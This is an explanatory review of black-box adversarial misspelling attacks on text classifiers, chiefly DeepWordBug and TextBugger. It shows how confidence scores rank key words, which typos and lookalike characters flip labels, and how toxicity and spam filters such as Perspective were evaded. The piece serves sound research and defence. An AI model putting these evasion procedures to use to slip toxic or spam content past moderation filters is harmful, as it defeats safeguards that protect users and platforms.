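# DeepWordBug, TextBugger and other attacks that find a text classifier's key words and misspell them

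## How a classifier's confidence score reveals which words to misspell

DeepWordBug and TextBugger are two methods for fooling a text classifier, a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as toxic or non-toxic. Each looks for the few words that most affect the classifier's decision and misspells them, so that a person can still understand the text but the classifier gives it a different label. Neither needs access to the model's internals. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, and Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) built on the idea in *TEXTBUGGER* and used it to attack commercial services. Companies use such classifiers to block spam, sort reviews by sentiment and flag abusive comments, so some people have an obvious motive to evade them.

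The attacks are possible because many classifiers return a confidence score along with the label, usually between 0 and 1. ParallelDots, one of the services that Li and colleagues attacked, gives every text a score for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The three scores add up to 1, and the highest one decides the label. If changing one word lowers the "negative" score from 0.97 to 0.80, the attacker learns that the word matters, even though the label is still "negative".

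### How a model turns a word into numbers

A neural network does arithmetic on vectors (lists of numbers), so a text classifier must first convert words into vectors. A word-level model does this with a dictionary that its builders fix before training. Each word in the dictionary has its own vector, while all other strings share the vector of a placeholder called the unknown token. Changing "stupid" to "stuipd" therefore replaces a vector that the model learned from many rude comments with the one it uses for rare surnames and random keystrokes, so what it learned about "stupid" no longer applies.

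Almost any typo will work, because the result is unlikely to be in the classifier's dictionary. Gao and colleagues count about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. This comparison slightly overstates the attack's odds, because a typo is not a random string. Changing one letter can turn "film" into "firm" or "fill", and short words become other words this way far more often than long ones. In *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, Samanta and Mehta (2017) allowed only typos that are themselves English words, such as "god" for "good", on the grounds that people and spell checkers notice the rest.

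People cope well with bad spelling. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) cites psycholinguistic research in which readers handled words with shuffled inner letters with high accuracy. The attacks rely on misspellings that people can still read but that aren't in the classifier's dictionary.

A character-level model has no word list, so a misspelling doesn't become an unknown word. The model represents each character as a vector of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the letter (third place for "c"). Writing "flim" for "film" changes only two vectors out of several hundred, but that can be enough to change the classification. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tested a character-level network that sorts short encyclopedia-style descriptions into 14 categories. The network classified a text about the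 comedy *Maisie* as Film with 99.6% confidence. Misspelling one "film" as "flim" changed the classification to Company, with 99.0% confidence. They used the model's internals to find where to put the typo, so the example shows that such typos exist but not how common they are.

Most newer models use a subword tokenizer, which splits a rare or misspelled word into fragments in its vocabulary. "Stuipd" might become "stu", "ip" and "d". These fragments give the model more information than a placeholder for an unknown word would, but together they may not resemble "stupid". How much a typo affects such a model has to be tested.

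### What the attacker can see, and how to count a win

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker only sends texts, called queries, and reads the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they go through the same interface as ordinary use. But commercial services limit free use, as Li and colleagues point out, so an attack that needs thousands of queries per text may not be worth running.

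NIST also separates attacks that use confidence scores from attacks that get only the final label. An attacker who gets only the label can't see a drop in confidence from 0.97 to 0.80, and notices a change only when the label flips. Attackers who lack access to a model can also use transfer, which means altering a text until it fools a different model and then trying the same text on the target.

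Edit distance (here, Levenshtein distance) measures how much an attack has changed a text. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The distance from "idiot" to "idiiot" is 1. The distance from "stupid" to "stuipd" is 2, because swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits.

The DeepWordBug and TextBugger papers measure success differently, so their headline numbers are easy to misread when compared. The DeepWordBug paper reports the fall in accuracy, where accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. In one test, a word-level model's accuracy on news articles dropped from 90.5% to 36.1%. The paper reports this fall of 54 percentage points as a 60% decrease, because 54 is about 60% of 90.5. The TextBugger paper reports a success rate, the share of attacked texts whose label the attack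 changed.

Suppose a classifier gets 905 of 1,000 texts right before the attack and 361 after it. If the attacker altered only the 905, 544 of them flipped. The success rate is then 60%, the same as the relative drop in accuracy, so the two papers' measures agree. If the attacker altered all 1,000, the measures can differ, because some of the 95 texts the classifier originally got wrong may flip to the correct label. Each of those flips counts as a success for the attack but raises the classifier's accuracy.

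### Scoring a word by deleting it

To find out how much a word matters, take it out and ask again. Write F(text) for the confidence that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the full text. For a text of n words, the importance score of the word in position i is

importance(wᵢ) = F(w₁, …, wₙ) − F(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, wᵢ₊₁, …, wₙ)

that is, the score of the full text minus the score of the text without that word. This is the form that Li and colleagues use for words in TextBugger's black-box version. DeepWordBug has four variants of its own, one of which puts the unknown token in the word's place instead of deleting it.

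In this example, which uses invented numbers, a classifier with two labels, positive and negative, receives "This film was truly awful" and returns "negative" with a confidence of 0.94. The attacker then sends five shortened versions of the sentence.

| Word removed | Text sent | Confidence in "negative" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| This | film was truly awful | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| film | This was truly awful | 0.95 | −0.01 |
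| was | This film truly awful | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| truly | This film was awful | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| awful | This film was truly | 0.41 | 0.53 |

After six queries, one for the full text and one for each word, "awful" has by far the highest score. The attacker now changes "awful" to "awfl" in the full sentence and sends it as a seventh query. If the classifier's confidence in "negative" drops to 0.43, the label has flipped and the attack has succeeded. If it only drops to 0.55, the attacker misspells "truly" next. The word "film" has a score below zero because removing it made the classifier more confident, so misspelling it would probably work against the attacker.

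The attacker scores a word by deleting it, but the attack misspells it. These two changes have similar effects on a word-level model, because it replaces the misspelled word with the unknown token. Their effects differ more on a character-level model, which still receives most of the word's letters.

Real scores can be as lopsided as the invented ones. A revised version of the paper by Liang and colleagues, which cites DeepWordBug, applies the same idea to a 70-word description of the television series *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, which their character-level network labelled Film with 95.5% confidence. They replaced each word with spaces, one word at a time, keeping the text the same length because the network is sensitive to layout. Confidence fell to 53.3% without "television" and to 68.6% without "British", but rose to 98.2% without the opening "Edward". They also listed the most influential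 words for each category, once by this method and once with gradients, and about 80% of the entries were the same. On their models, an attacker who saw only the scores could therefore find most of the influential words that gradients would identify.

Because the score is calculated by removing one word at a time, it can miss important words when another word gives the classifier the same evidence. In "They are stupid and ignorant", a classifier may stay confident without "stupid" because "ignorant" is still there, and vice versa. Both words then look unimportant, although misspelling both could change the classifier's decision.

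The other drawback is time, because a long text needs a query for every word. In 2017, Samanta and Mehta defined a deletion score with an extra rule for words whose removal flips the label. For these words, they add the confidence in the old label to the confidence in the new one, which raises the words in the ranking. They judged the score too slow to compute for texts of several paragraphs, so they estimated it from gradients, which is faster but requires white-box access.

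### Spam filters, erased words and "idiiot"

Spammers were misspelling words to get past filters long before anyone tried it on a neural network. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces the research field to work on spam filters in 2004. The practice was well established by then. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, list splitting words with spaces and substituting letters among the usual tricks, and Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, give the example "vi@gra". Wittel and Wu noticed that hardly anyone but a spammer writes this way, so once a filter has trained on a few such messages, the odd spelling is itself a sign of spam.

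Lowd and Meek added legitimate-looking words to spam instead of disguising the spammy ones, but they found those words in a similar way to the later attacks. They assumed the attacker could see only the filter's label for each message. Their procedure starts with one spam message and one legitimate message, and changes the legitimate one a word at a time until the filter labels it spam. The last change leaves two messages that differ by one word, one labeled legitimate and the other spam. The procedure then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that is barely labeled spam. Any word that switches the label back to legitimate is a "good word". With word lists built from such queries, adding 30 words got half of the blocked spam through the filter. Without queries, it took up to 150 words.

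The deletion score came from research on explaining models. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from sentences in film reviews and recorded how the log probability of the correct label changed. For their most accurate network, the top-ranked words were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". They were just as interested in words whose removal helped the network, like "bonehead" in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", because those words show where it goes wrong. They also trained a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. In a footnote, they call this closely related to generating adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) but note two differences. Adversarial examples usually expose a model's flaws and do little to explain its decisions, and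 the earlier methods for generating them made continuous changes to the input's numbers, while erasure removes whole words.

A few months later, a group at the University of Washington attacked Perspective, a live service from Google and its sister unit Jigsaw, by hand. Perspective scores how toxic a comment is, meaning how likely it is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Its developers trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people, and put up a demonstration page where anyone could score a phrase. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine phrases from that page and altered the insults in them. A comment on climate change that called anyone who disagreed an "idiot" scored 84%, but only 20% with "idiiot". "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89% to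 17% when they swapped two letters to make "stuipd", and another phrase fell from 86% to 2% when they added a dot to make "st.upid".

They also tried the reverse, keeping the insult intact but negating it. With "You're not an idiot", the climate comment still scored 73%. The two results suggest that the score depended largely on the insulting word and rather little on the sentence around it, and misspelling a single word works best when that is the case.

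Because the nine phrases were chosen and all were successes, they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The test also leaves it unclear how Perspective handled typos. Hosseini and colleagues found that it gave most misspelled and random words the same toxicity score, 34%, as it would if it treated them all as a single unknown token. But in that case any typo should have worked about as well as another, and they found Perspective somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words. The edits that succeeded tended to work in other phrases too, so an attacker could collect them in a dictionary and reuse them.

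Perspective seems to have stayed vulnerable. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a study mainly of the negation problem, found no significant improvement since the Washington test. Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Hosseini and colleagues chose which words to misspell by eye. This is easy with insults, since anyone can see which word to misspell in "It's stupid and wrong". It is much harder in a 200-word film review, or in a text where the classifier relies on a word no reader would suspect, as Liang and colleagues' network relied on "British" to recognise a film. Hosseini's group saw Perspective's score after every attempt but used it only to check whether an edit had worked. They had no procedure for working out from the scores alone which words to misspell in an arbitrary text.

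## DeepWordBug: four ways to rank words, then random typos

DeepWordBug supplies the procedure that Hosseini's group lacked. It ranks the words of a text by importance score, then misspells them in that order until it has used up a fixed number of character edits. It changes a letter or two in each word at random, without searching for the typo that would work best.

Gao and colleagues presented the attack at a security workshop in 2018. The attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 99% to 40% on Enron spam collection emails and from 87% to 26% on IMDB film reviews. A longer version of the paper drops IMDB, uses the full Enron collection and adds seven much larger datasets.

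### Four scores for the same word

As before, F(text) is the classifier's confidence in the label it chose for the full text, and w₁, …, wₙ are the text's n words. The score closest to plain deletion is called Replace-1. It puts the unknown token, written u here, in the word's place and measures how far the confidence falls:

Replace-1(wᵢ) = F(w₁, …, wₙ) − F(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, u, wᵢ₊₁, …, wₙ)

An outsider can't insert the unknown token directly but can insert a nonsense string such as "zqxv", which a word-level model converts to that token.

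The next two scores cut the text short instead of leaving a hole in it. The Temporal Head Score feeds the classifier the text from its first word up to wᵢ, then the same stretch without wᵢ, and takes the difference. The Temporal Tail Score does this from the other end:

Head(wᵢ) = F(w₁, …, wᵢ) − F(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Tail(wᵢ) = F(wᵢ, …, wₙ) − F(wᵢ₊₁, …, wₙ)

The Combined Score adds the two, with a weight λ that the attacker chooses:

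Combined(wᵢ) = Head(wᵢ) + λ · Tail(wᵢ)

Suppose a classifier labels the review "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" positive with a confidence of 0.96 and gives an empty text 0.50. These numbers and those below are invented, and λ is 1.

| Word | Confidence with the word replaced | Replace-1 | Confidence in the text up to this word | Head | Confidence in the text from this word on | Tail | Combined |
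|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| definitely | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| my | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| favorite | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| restaurant | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The head score of "favorite" is the confidence for "This is definitely my favorite" (0.95) minus the confidence for "This is definitely my" (0.62). Its tail score is the confidence for "favorite restaurant" (0.91) minus the confidence for "restaurant" alone (0.53). All four scores rank "favorite" first by a wide margin, so the choice of score hardly matters for this sentence.

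It matters more when two words carry the same evidence. The head scores always add up to the confidence for the full text minus the confidence for an empty one, which is 0.46 here, and so do the tail scores. The whole change in confidence is therefore divided among the words. Replace-1 scores don't have to add up to this difference, and they can all be close to zero. In "They are stupid and ignorant", for example, removing either insult alone barely changes the result. If the confidence in "toxic" is 0.10 for "They are", 0.90 for "They are stupid" and 0.95 for the whole sentence, the head score gives nearly all the credit to "stupid". The tail score starts from the other end, so it gives the credit to "ignorant". The Combined Score ranks both words high, which an attacker needs because misspelling only one of them would fail.

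Cutting a text short can mislead the classifier, because it then scores only part of a sentence. In "The food was not bad", which a good classifier labels positive, the word "not" is essential. But "The food was not" sounds like the start of a complaint, so "not" may get a head score below zero. The tail score compares the classifier's output for "not bad" with its output for "bad", which shows how much "not" matters. English usually puts words like "not" and "hardly" before the words they modify, which may be one reason the tail score did better than the head score in the experiments.

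### Typos until the budget runs out

With the words ranked, DeepWordBug applies one of four character edits to each word in turn, at a random place in the word.

| Edit | "favorite" becomes | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | favroite | 2 |
| Substitute a random letter | favorhte | 1 |
| Delete a letter | favorte | 1 |
| Insert a random letter | favoriqte | 1 |

The attacker limits the total edit distance, which is 30 in the main experiments. The program works down the ranking from the top word, misspelling each one until the total reaches the limit. That allows 30 misspelled words with substitutions, deletions or insertions, but only 15 with swaps, because each swap counts as two edits.

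The published loop never checks whether the attack has already worked. In the restaurant review, a typo in "favorite" would lower the confidence to 0.58, and another in "definitely" might flip the label. The loop would still continue until it had misspelled every word, producing something like "Tihs si defniitely ym favroite restuarant" without using up its edit budget.

This wastes information that the attacker has already used queries to get. On a word-level model, a typo turns a word into the unknown token, and Replace-1 has already tested that change for every word. If one of those replacements flips the label, the attacker knows before making any typos that misspelling that word will be enough. The scores are less informative about changing several words at once, but the attacker can check the effect with one query after each typo.

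The loop saves queries because it misspells words without querying the classifier. Nearly all the queries go to ranking the words. Replace-1 needs one query per word, plus one for the full text, so it takes about 42 queries for the average AG's News text (41 words) and about 191 for the average Enron email (190 words). On a character-level model, the attack ranks single characters instead of words, which takes hundreds of queries even for a short article.

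The temporal scores were designed for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update their internal state after each word. Someone running such a network can read off a confidence after every word and so get all the head scores in a single pass. A customer of a commercial service gets only the final confidence and has to send "This", "This is", "This is definitely" and so on as separate queries. A single pass also isn't enough for a network that reads in both directions, like the one in the main experiments, because the backward reading starts from a different word each time the text is cut. The Combined Score also needs texts shortened from the other end, so an outsider has to send about 2n queries.

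OpenAttack, a code library that includes a version of DeepWordBug, does send each shortened text separately, but it ranks words incorrectly for three of the four scores. The code sorts words by a stored number, lowest first. This is correct for Replace-1, where the number is the confidence that remains after the replacement, so the most important word has the lowest value. For the other three scores, the number is the size of the change in confidence, so the same sort puts the least important words first. Comparing the four scores with this code would make Replace-1 look much better than it is. By default, the library uses Replace-1, changes at most five words, and replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Like the original, it makes all its changes before it checks the label.

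Later work tries to reduce the number of queries from one per word. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022), which uses synonyms rather than typos, describes this kind of ranking as inefficient. Its method instead fits a simple statistical model to the attacker's earlier queries and their outcomes, then uses the model to guess which words in the next text are worth changing.

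### Results on eight datasets

Gao and colleagues attacked two kinds of network on eight tasks. The Word-LSTM is a recurrent network that processes each text word by word, forwards and backwards. The Char-CNN is a nine-layer network that detects patterns in short runs of characters. Three of the tasks are sorting news into four topics (AG's News), encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia) and questions into ten subjects (Yahoo! Answers). Amazon and Yelp reviews provide two tasks each, one with ratings from one to five stars as labels and one with only positive and negative. The last task is classifying Enron emails as spam or legitimate.

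The table gives accuracy in percent, before the attack and after substitutions with a limit of 30. "Random" means the program misspelled words, or blanked out characters, without ranking them first.

| Dataset | Word-LSTM before | Random | Replace-1 | Tail | Char-CNN before | Random | Replace-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 90.5 | 89.3 | 36.1 | 21.3 | 90.0 | 82.4 | 30.8 |
| Amazon, five ratings | 62.0 | 61.1 | 18.6 | 17.0 | 61.1 | 51.0 | 25.6 |
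| Amazon, two labels | 95.5 | 93.9 | 40.7 | 42.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 46.4 |
| DBPedia | 98.7 | 95.2 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 74.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 73.4 | 65.7 | 27.9 | 26.5 | 71.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 |
| Yelp, five ratings | 64.7 | 60.9 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 63.5 | 52.6 | 27.6 |
| Yelp, two labels | 95.9 | 95.4 | 37.8 | 34.5 | 95.3 | 91.2 | 42.8 |
| Enron | 96.4 | 67.8 | 39.1 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 85.5 | 76.4 |

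The Word-LSTM lost an average of 68% of its accuracy when the attack ranked words by the tail score, compared with 7% when it chose them at random. The Char-CNN lost 48.6% with Replace-1, compared with 11% for random choice. These are relative drops, not percentage points.

With the tail score, the Word-LSTM's accuracy on all three two-label tasks fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. This can happen because the attack misspells the words that support the current label and leaves the others alone. If the typos had removed all the evidence, accuracy should have been near 50%. But if a positive review loses only its 30 most favourable words, a complaint about parking may be the main evidence left, and the classifier may label the review negative.

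Both headline averages use the score that worked best on that network, but an attacker who doesn't know what kind of network a service uses can't choose that way. On the Word-LSTM, Tail averaged 68%, Combined 64%, Replace-1 63% and Head 44%. Combined beat Tail on four of the eight datasets and lost on the other four, so adding the head score brought no clear gain. On the Char-CNN, Replace-1 averaged 48.6%, far ahead of Tail at 32% and Combined at 30%. Head averaged 11%, no better than picking characters at random. This is unsurprising, since one more letter at the end of a half-finished word gives a classifier very little information. An attacker who had to choose one score in advance would do best with Replace-1, which is also the usual choice in later code, including the version in TextAttack, another library of text attacks.

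The Char-CNN's losses varied widely around the average. It lost between 51% and 66% of its accuracy on six of the datasets, but only 24% on DBPedia and 20% on Enron. An attack could succeed with very few changes. In one news item about a trial in Saudi Arabia, blanking out one letter in "could" and one in "reform" changed the label from World (0.82 confidence) to Sci/Tech (0.81).

### Two baselines that need a second look

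The comparison with random choice is meant to show that the ranking makes the attack effective. On AG's News, though, the random attack did almost implausibly little damage. Misspelling 30 words in a text of 41 leaves only 11 intact, yet the Word-LSTM's accuracy dropped only from 90.5% to 89.3%. Any two selections of 30 words out of 41 also share at least 19, so the random and ranked attacks changed largely the same words, if both changed all 30 they were allowed. Perhaps 11 random words are enough to tell sports from business. Or perhaps the random attack changed fewer words than the limit allowed, for example by picking the same word twice, in which case the ranking adds less than the table suggests. The gap between 89.3% and the ranked attack's 21.3% is so large that ranking surely helps, but it would be risky to rely on its exact size.

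The other baseline uses gradients, which require white-box access, yet it did worse than DeepWordBug overall. The paper reports that the gradient attack cut the Word-LSTM's accuracy on AG's News from 90.5% to 48.5%, but it prints this as a 10.13% decrease instead of 46%. The table gives 10.13% for the next dataset too, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong row. The error also lowers the average decrease, which the paper gives as 16% but should be 21% if the accuracies are right. That is still far below Replace-1's 63%, so the ranking of the methods doesn't change. On the Char-CNN the gradient baseline averaged a 22% decrease, and on the Enron emails it beat all four of DeepWordBug's scoring methods, reducing accuracy to 69.0%, compared with 75.4% for the best of them.

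The gradient baseline did worse even though its attacker knows more about the classifier. A gradient describes only tiny changes in a word's vector, whereas a typo replaces the whole vector with a very different one. Replace-1 measures the effect of that replacement directly. The baseline also ranks words only by the size of the gradient, which doesn't show whether a change would raise or lower the classifier's confidence. In Liang and colleagues' tests, gradients picked out mostly the same words as erasing did. So the result is evidence against this particular use of gradients, and a white-box attacker with a better method might well outperform a black-box one.

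### How much of a text thirty edits change

Gao and colleagues point out that 30 edits affect only about 16% of the words in an average Enron email. That is the lowest share among their eight datasets, because the emails are the longest texts. Thirty words make up about 23% of an average Yelp review, 36% of an Amazon review, 55% of a DBPedia entry and 74% of an AG's News text. Any text of 30 words or fewer gets a typo in every word. Even in the Enron dataset, half of the emails have no more than 150 words, so the share for those is at least 20%.

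The limit allows the character-level attack to blank out 30 characters, probably about one in eight in an average AG's News text. The paper gives the average length as 603 characters, which would make it one in 20. But 603 characters for 41 words is almost 15 per word, while ordinary English averages about six, including the space, so the true length is probably nearer 250 characters.

To justify the limit, the paper cites an experiment in which readers coped with swapped letters but slowed down by about 11%, and it reports the judgement that most readers would understand the altered texts. Readers can understand a text and still notice that something is wrong with it. One of the paper's examples, a work email about gas pipelines, contains the run "tp hte caethage curve bs", in which "bs" stands for "as". Short words are damaged most, because a random substitution changes half of a two-letter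 word.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Improved Generation Method of Adversarial Example to Deceive NLP Deep Learning*, reran the attack on networks of their own and made the fixed budget their main complaint. With 30 misspelled words per text, their recurrent network's accuracy on AG's News fell from 92.6% to 20.0%, close to the original result. But they reprint a 65-word Yelp review with 27 typos in it, starting with "when i wnet to fry's otday ti was a graet experience", and no one would take that for ordinary carelessness. (It would have had 30 typos, except that swapping two identical letters changes nothing.)

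They also object to taking the words strictly from the top of the list. Each score measures the effect of changing one word while the rest stay the same, and the effects of 30 changes don't simply add up. A different 30 words may do more damage than the 30 with the highest individual scores.

Their repair uses an idea from TextFooler, a 2019 attack that replaces words with synonyms. After each typo, the program queries the classifier. If the confidence in the original label has gone up, the program undoes the typo and moves on, and if the label has flipped, it stops. The table compares this with the original attack on two word-level networks, one recurrent and one convolutional (TextCNN). The limit was 30 words for AG's News and 50 for Yelp, whose reviews averaged 146 words.

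| | AG's News, recurrent | AG's News, TextCNN | Yelp, recurrent | Yelp, TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 92.6% | 91.8% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| After the original attack | 20.0% | 32.7% | 36.1% | 47.5% |
| After the version that checks, same limit | 11.3% | 20.0% | 24.5% | 36.3% |
| Average words changed by that version | 10.1 | 12.9 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| After the version that checks, no limit | 6.5% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

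The version that checks its progress fooled the networks more often and changed only a third to a half as many words. Most of the typos in the original attack were therefore unnecessary, and a few made the attack less effective. The checking version needs an extra query for every typo it tries.

The number of misspelled words varied widely around these averages. A single typo was enough in some texts, but without a limit the program misspelled up to 116 words in an AG's News text and 447 in a Yelp review. Yuan and colleagues therefore restored the limit, accepting that the attack would fail on more texts.

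The DeepWordBug paper also tests smaller limits and reports that a limit of five edits produced many texts that fooled the classifier. Five typos in a 41-word news item is a much more worrying attack than 30. The limit of 30 has remained in use, however. *Lost In Translation* (2023), which studies whether altered texts still fool a classifier after translation into another language and back, lists it among its settings for DeepWordBug.

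### Other networks, other dictionaries, other typos

Gao and colleagues tested whether the attack transfers between four recurrent networks. Two processed text forwards only and two in both directions. In each pair, one network started from random word vectors and the other from GloVe, a public set of vectors learned from a large body of text. Texts altered to fool one network reduced the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

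These conditions favour transfer. All four networks are word-level, do the same task and have the same basic design, so a word that matters to one probably matters to the others, and a typo becomes the unknown token in all of them. Yuan and colleagues tested transfer between two different designs, a recurrent network and a TextCNN. On AG's News, texts made for the recurrent network cut the TextCNN's accuracy to 25.7%, lower than the 32.7% from texts made for the TextCNN itself. Texts made for the TextCNN cut the recurrent network's accuracy to 36.6%, compared with 20.0% for texts made for the recurrent network. The recurrent network seems to have produced the better ranking of words for both targets, so an attacker with a choice of stand-ins might gain by trying more than one. But both of these networks are word-level too, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to a model that handles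 spelling differently.

Four Word-LSTMs with dictionaries of between 5,000 and 20,000 words were about equally vulnerable. The extra words in the larger dictionaries were mostly rarer ones, spelled correctly, and a random typo is almost as likely to fall outside a list of 20,000 words as outside a list of 5,000. A larger dictionary helps only if it includes the misspellings.

The choice of edit made little difference either. Substituting, deleting or inserting a letter turns the word into the same unknown token, so the network receives the same input in all three cases. Swapping letters did worse, but only because each swap uses two units of the budget, so the attack reaches half as many words. The kind of typo starts to matter when a spell checker corrects the text before it reaches the classifier.

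When the attack works, the classifier often gives the wrong label with high confidence. About 90% of the altered Enron emails that fooled the Word-LSTM received the wrong label with a confidence above 0.9. An operator who had people check only the low-confidence results would therefore miss most of these emails.

### An unknown word can count as a sign of spam

The unknown token can carry information about the label, which the explanation so far leaves out. The network learns a vector for this token as it does for any other word, so how informative it is depends on the training data. In AG's News the token appears about equally often in every category. In the Enron emails, about 70% of its occurrences are in spam, which fits Wittel and Wu's observation that odd spellings can reveal spam.

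Each typo a spammer introduces replaces a word that may have counted as evidence of spam with a token that also counts as evidence of spam. The typo helps the spammer only if the original word was stronger evidence. Misspelling "refinance" may well help, while misspelling "meeting" would make the message look more like spam.

The same bias makes it easy to push a message the other way, from legitimate to spam. This probably explains why random typos, which had little effect elsewhere, cut the Word-LSTM's accuracy on Enron from 96.4% to 67.8%. Unknown tokens make an ordinary work email look like spam, whichever words they replace. The bias may also explain why the network made its mistakes on these emails with such high confidence. Gao and colleagues found a similar imbalance between labels. In one test, accuracy fell to 20% on the negative class but only to 60% on the positive one. They suggest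 that a biased unknown token may be the cause.

The 73% drop in accuracy on Enron, one of the largest in the Word-LSTM results, therefore gives equal weight to spam that gets through the filter and legitimate email that lands in the spam folder. An attacker wants the first, but the sender of a legitimate email has no reason to want the second. A spammer would need to know the success rate on spam alone, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

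DeepWordBug can make spam pass as harmless, which is the direction useful to a spammer. One of the paper's examples is a spam message offering cheap refinancing, to which the network gave a spam score of 0.9995. Its sender had already split "refinance" into "ref inance", without fooling the filter. DeepWordBug misspelled two other words, writing "nwes" for "news" and "thuosands" for "thousands", and the score fell to 0.14. The email about gas pipelines went from 0.002 to 1, but only after typos in 14 of its words. Three other words, "objection", "mapping" and "opposed", were already missing from the dictionary, so the original email had been classified as harmless despite containing three unknown tokens.

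## TextBugger: ranking sentences, then words, then choosing the best misspelling

DeepWordBug queries the classifier once for every word in a text, then misspells the highest-scoring words at random without checking whether the typos work. TextBugger first finds the sentences that matter to the classification and scores only the words in them, which can avoid many queries on a long text. It uses some of those queries to try several changes to each word, and keeps the most damaging one. Li and colleagues released the attack in December 2018 and presented it two months later at NDSS, a computer security conference.

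### From the document to the sentence to the word

Suppose a service labels a film review negative. The attacker's program splits the review into sentences and sends each one to the service on its own. It drops every sentence whose label differs from that of the whole review and sorts the others by confidence, highest first. For a short review, with invented numbers, this might give:

| Sentence sent on its own | Label | Confidence in "negative" | What the program does |
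|---|---|---|---|
| We saw it on opening night. | positive | 0.46 | Drops it |
| The lead actor is charming. | positive | 0.03 | Drops it |
| The plot is a dreadful mess. | negative | 0.97 | Attacks it first |
| I wanted my money back. | negative | 0.81 | Attacks it second |

The reasoning behind this step is that most sentences in a review state facts and only a few carry the opinion.

Next the program scores each word in "The plot is a dreadful mess" by deleting it and measuring how far the classifier's confidence in "negative" falls. Suppose "dreadful" ranks highest. The program makes up to five altered versions of the word, tries each one in the review and keeps whichever lowers that confidence the most. If the review now gets a different label, the attack has succeeded. If not, the program keeps the change and goes on to the next word in the ranking, and later to the next sentence. The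 attack fails if the program runs out of sentences or the altered review is no longer similar enough to the original.

In the white-box version, the attacker skips the sentence step and ranks all the words by the partial derivative of the classifier's confidence in the current label with respect to each word. The five changes and the similarity check stay the same.

The score a sentence gets on its own is only a rough guide to how much changing it would affect the label of the whole review. If a review has six angry sentences, each may score 0.95 alone, but after the attacker alters one, the other five can keep the label negative. Scoring sentences separately also removes their context. "I expected a masterpiece" sounds like praise, so the program would drop it, even if it counts as a complaint in the full review. In a sarcastic review, every sentence might sound positive by itself, and the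 program would then drop them all and stop without changing any letters.

The published steps can't be exactly what the researchers ran. Read literally, they change every word in the highest-ranked sentence before moving to the second. But in one example from Li and colleagues, Amazon's sentiment service labelled a 61-word review of a Jodie Foster film negative with 100% confidence, and three changes made the label positive with 89% confidence: "Unf0rtunately" and "terrib1e" in a sentence of 21 words, and "wea k" in a sentence of five. Most of the words in both sentences were unchanged, so the program must have moved on early or discarded changes that didn't help, though the published steps include no rule for either.

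### Five changes, one of which isn't a misspelling

| Change | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | Only in words shorter than six characters | "weak" to "wea k" |
| Delete a letter | Never the first or last letter | "foolish" to "folish" |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Never the first or last letter, and only in words longer than four letters | "foolish" to "fooilsh" |
| Substitute a character | Use a lookalike, such as "0" for "o", or a neighbouring key, such as "n" for "m" | "foolish" to "fo0lish" |
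| Substitute the whole word | Use one of its five nearest neighbours among the GloVe word vectors | "foolish" to "silly" |

TextBugger's rule against changing the first and last letters fits the research on how well people read words with shuffled inner letters. DeepWordBug has no such rule and can turn "the" into "hte". TextBugger inserts spaces only into short words because a long word might split into two real ones, as "heartless" does into "heart less". Short words can also split this way, as "below" does into "be low", but less often.

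Under the two length rules, only five-letter words qualify for all five changes, because longer words can't take a space and shorter ones can't take a swap. Most words therefore have at most four candidates. The rules would also forbid "flim" for "film", the typo that fooled Liang and colleagues' network. But Li and colleagues don't follow the rules consistently. Their examples include "f oolish", "awfull y" and "clich es", all from seven-letter words, and in one comment that fooled Perspective they swap the last two letters of a four-letter swear word.

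The fifth change replaces a word with a different word instead of misspelling it. TextBugger's success rates therefore combine two kinds of attack and don't show how well misspelling alone would work.

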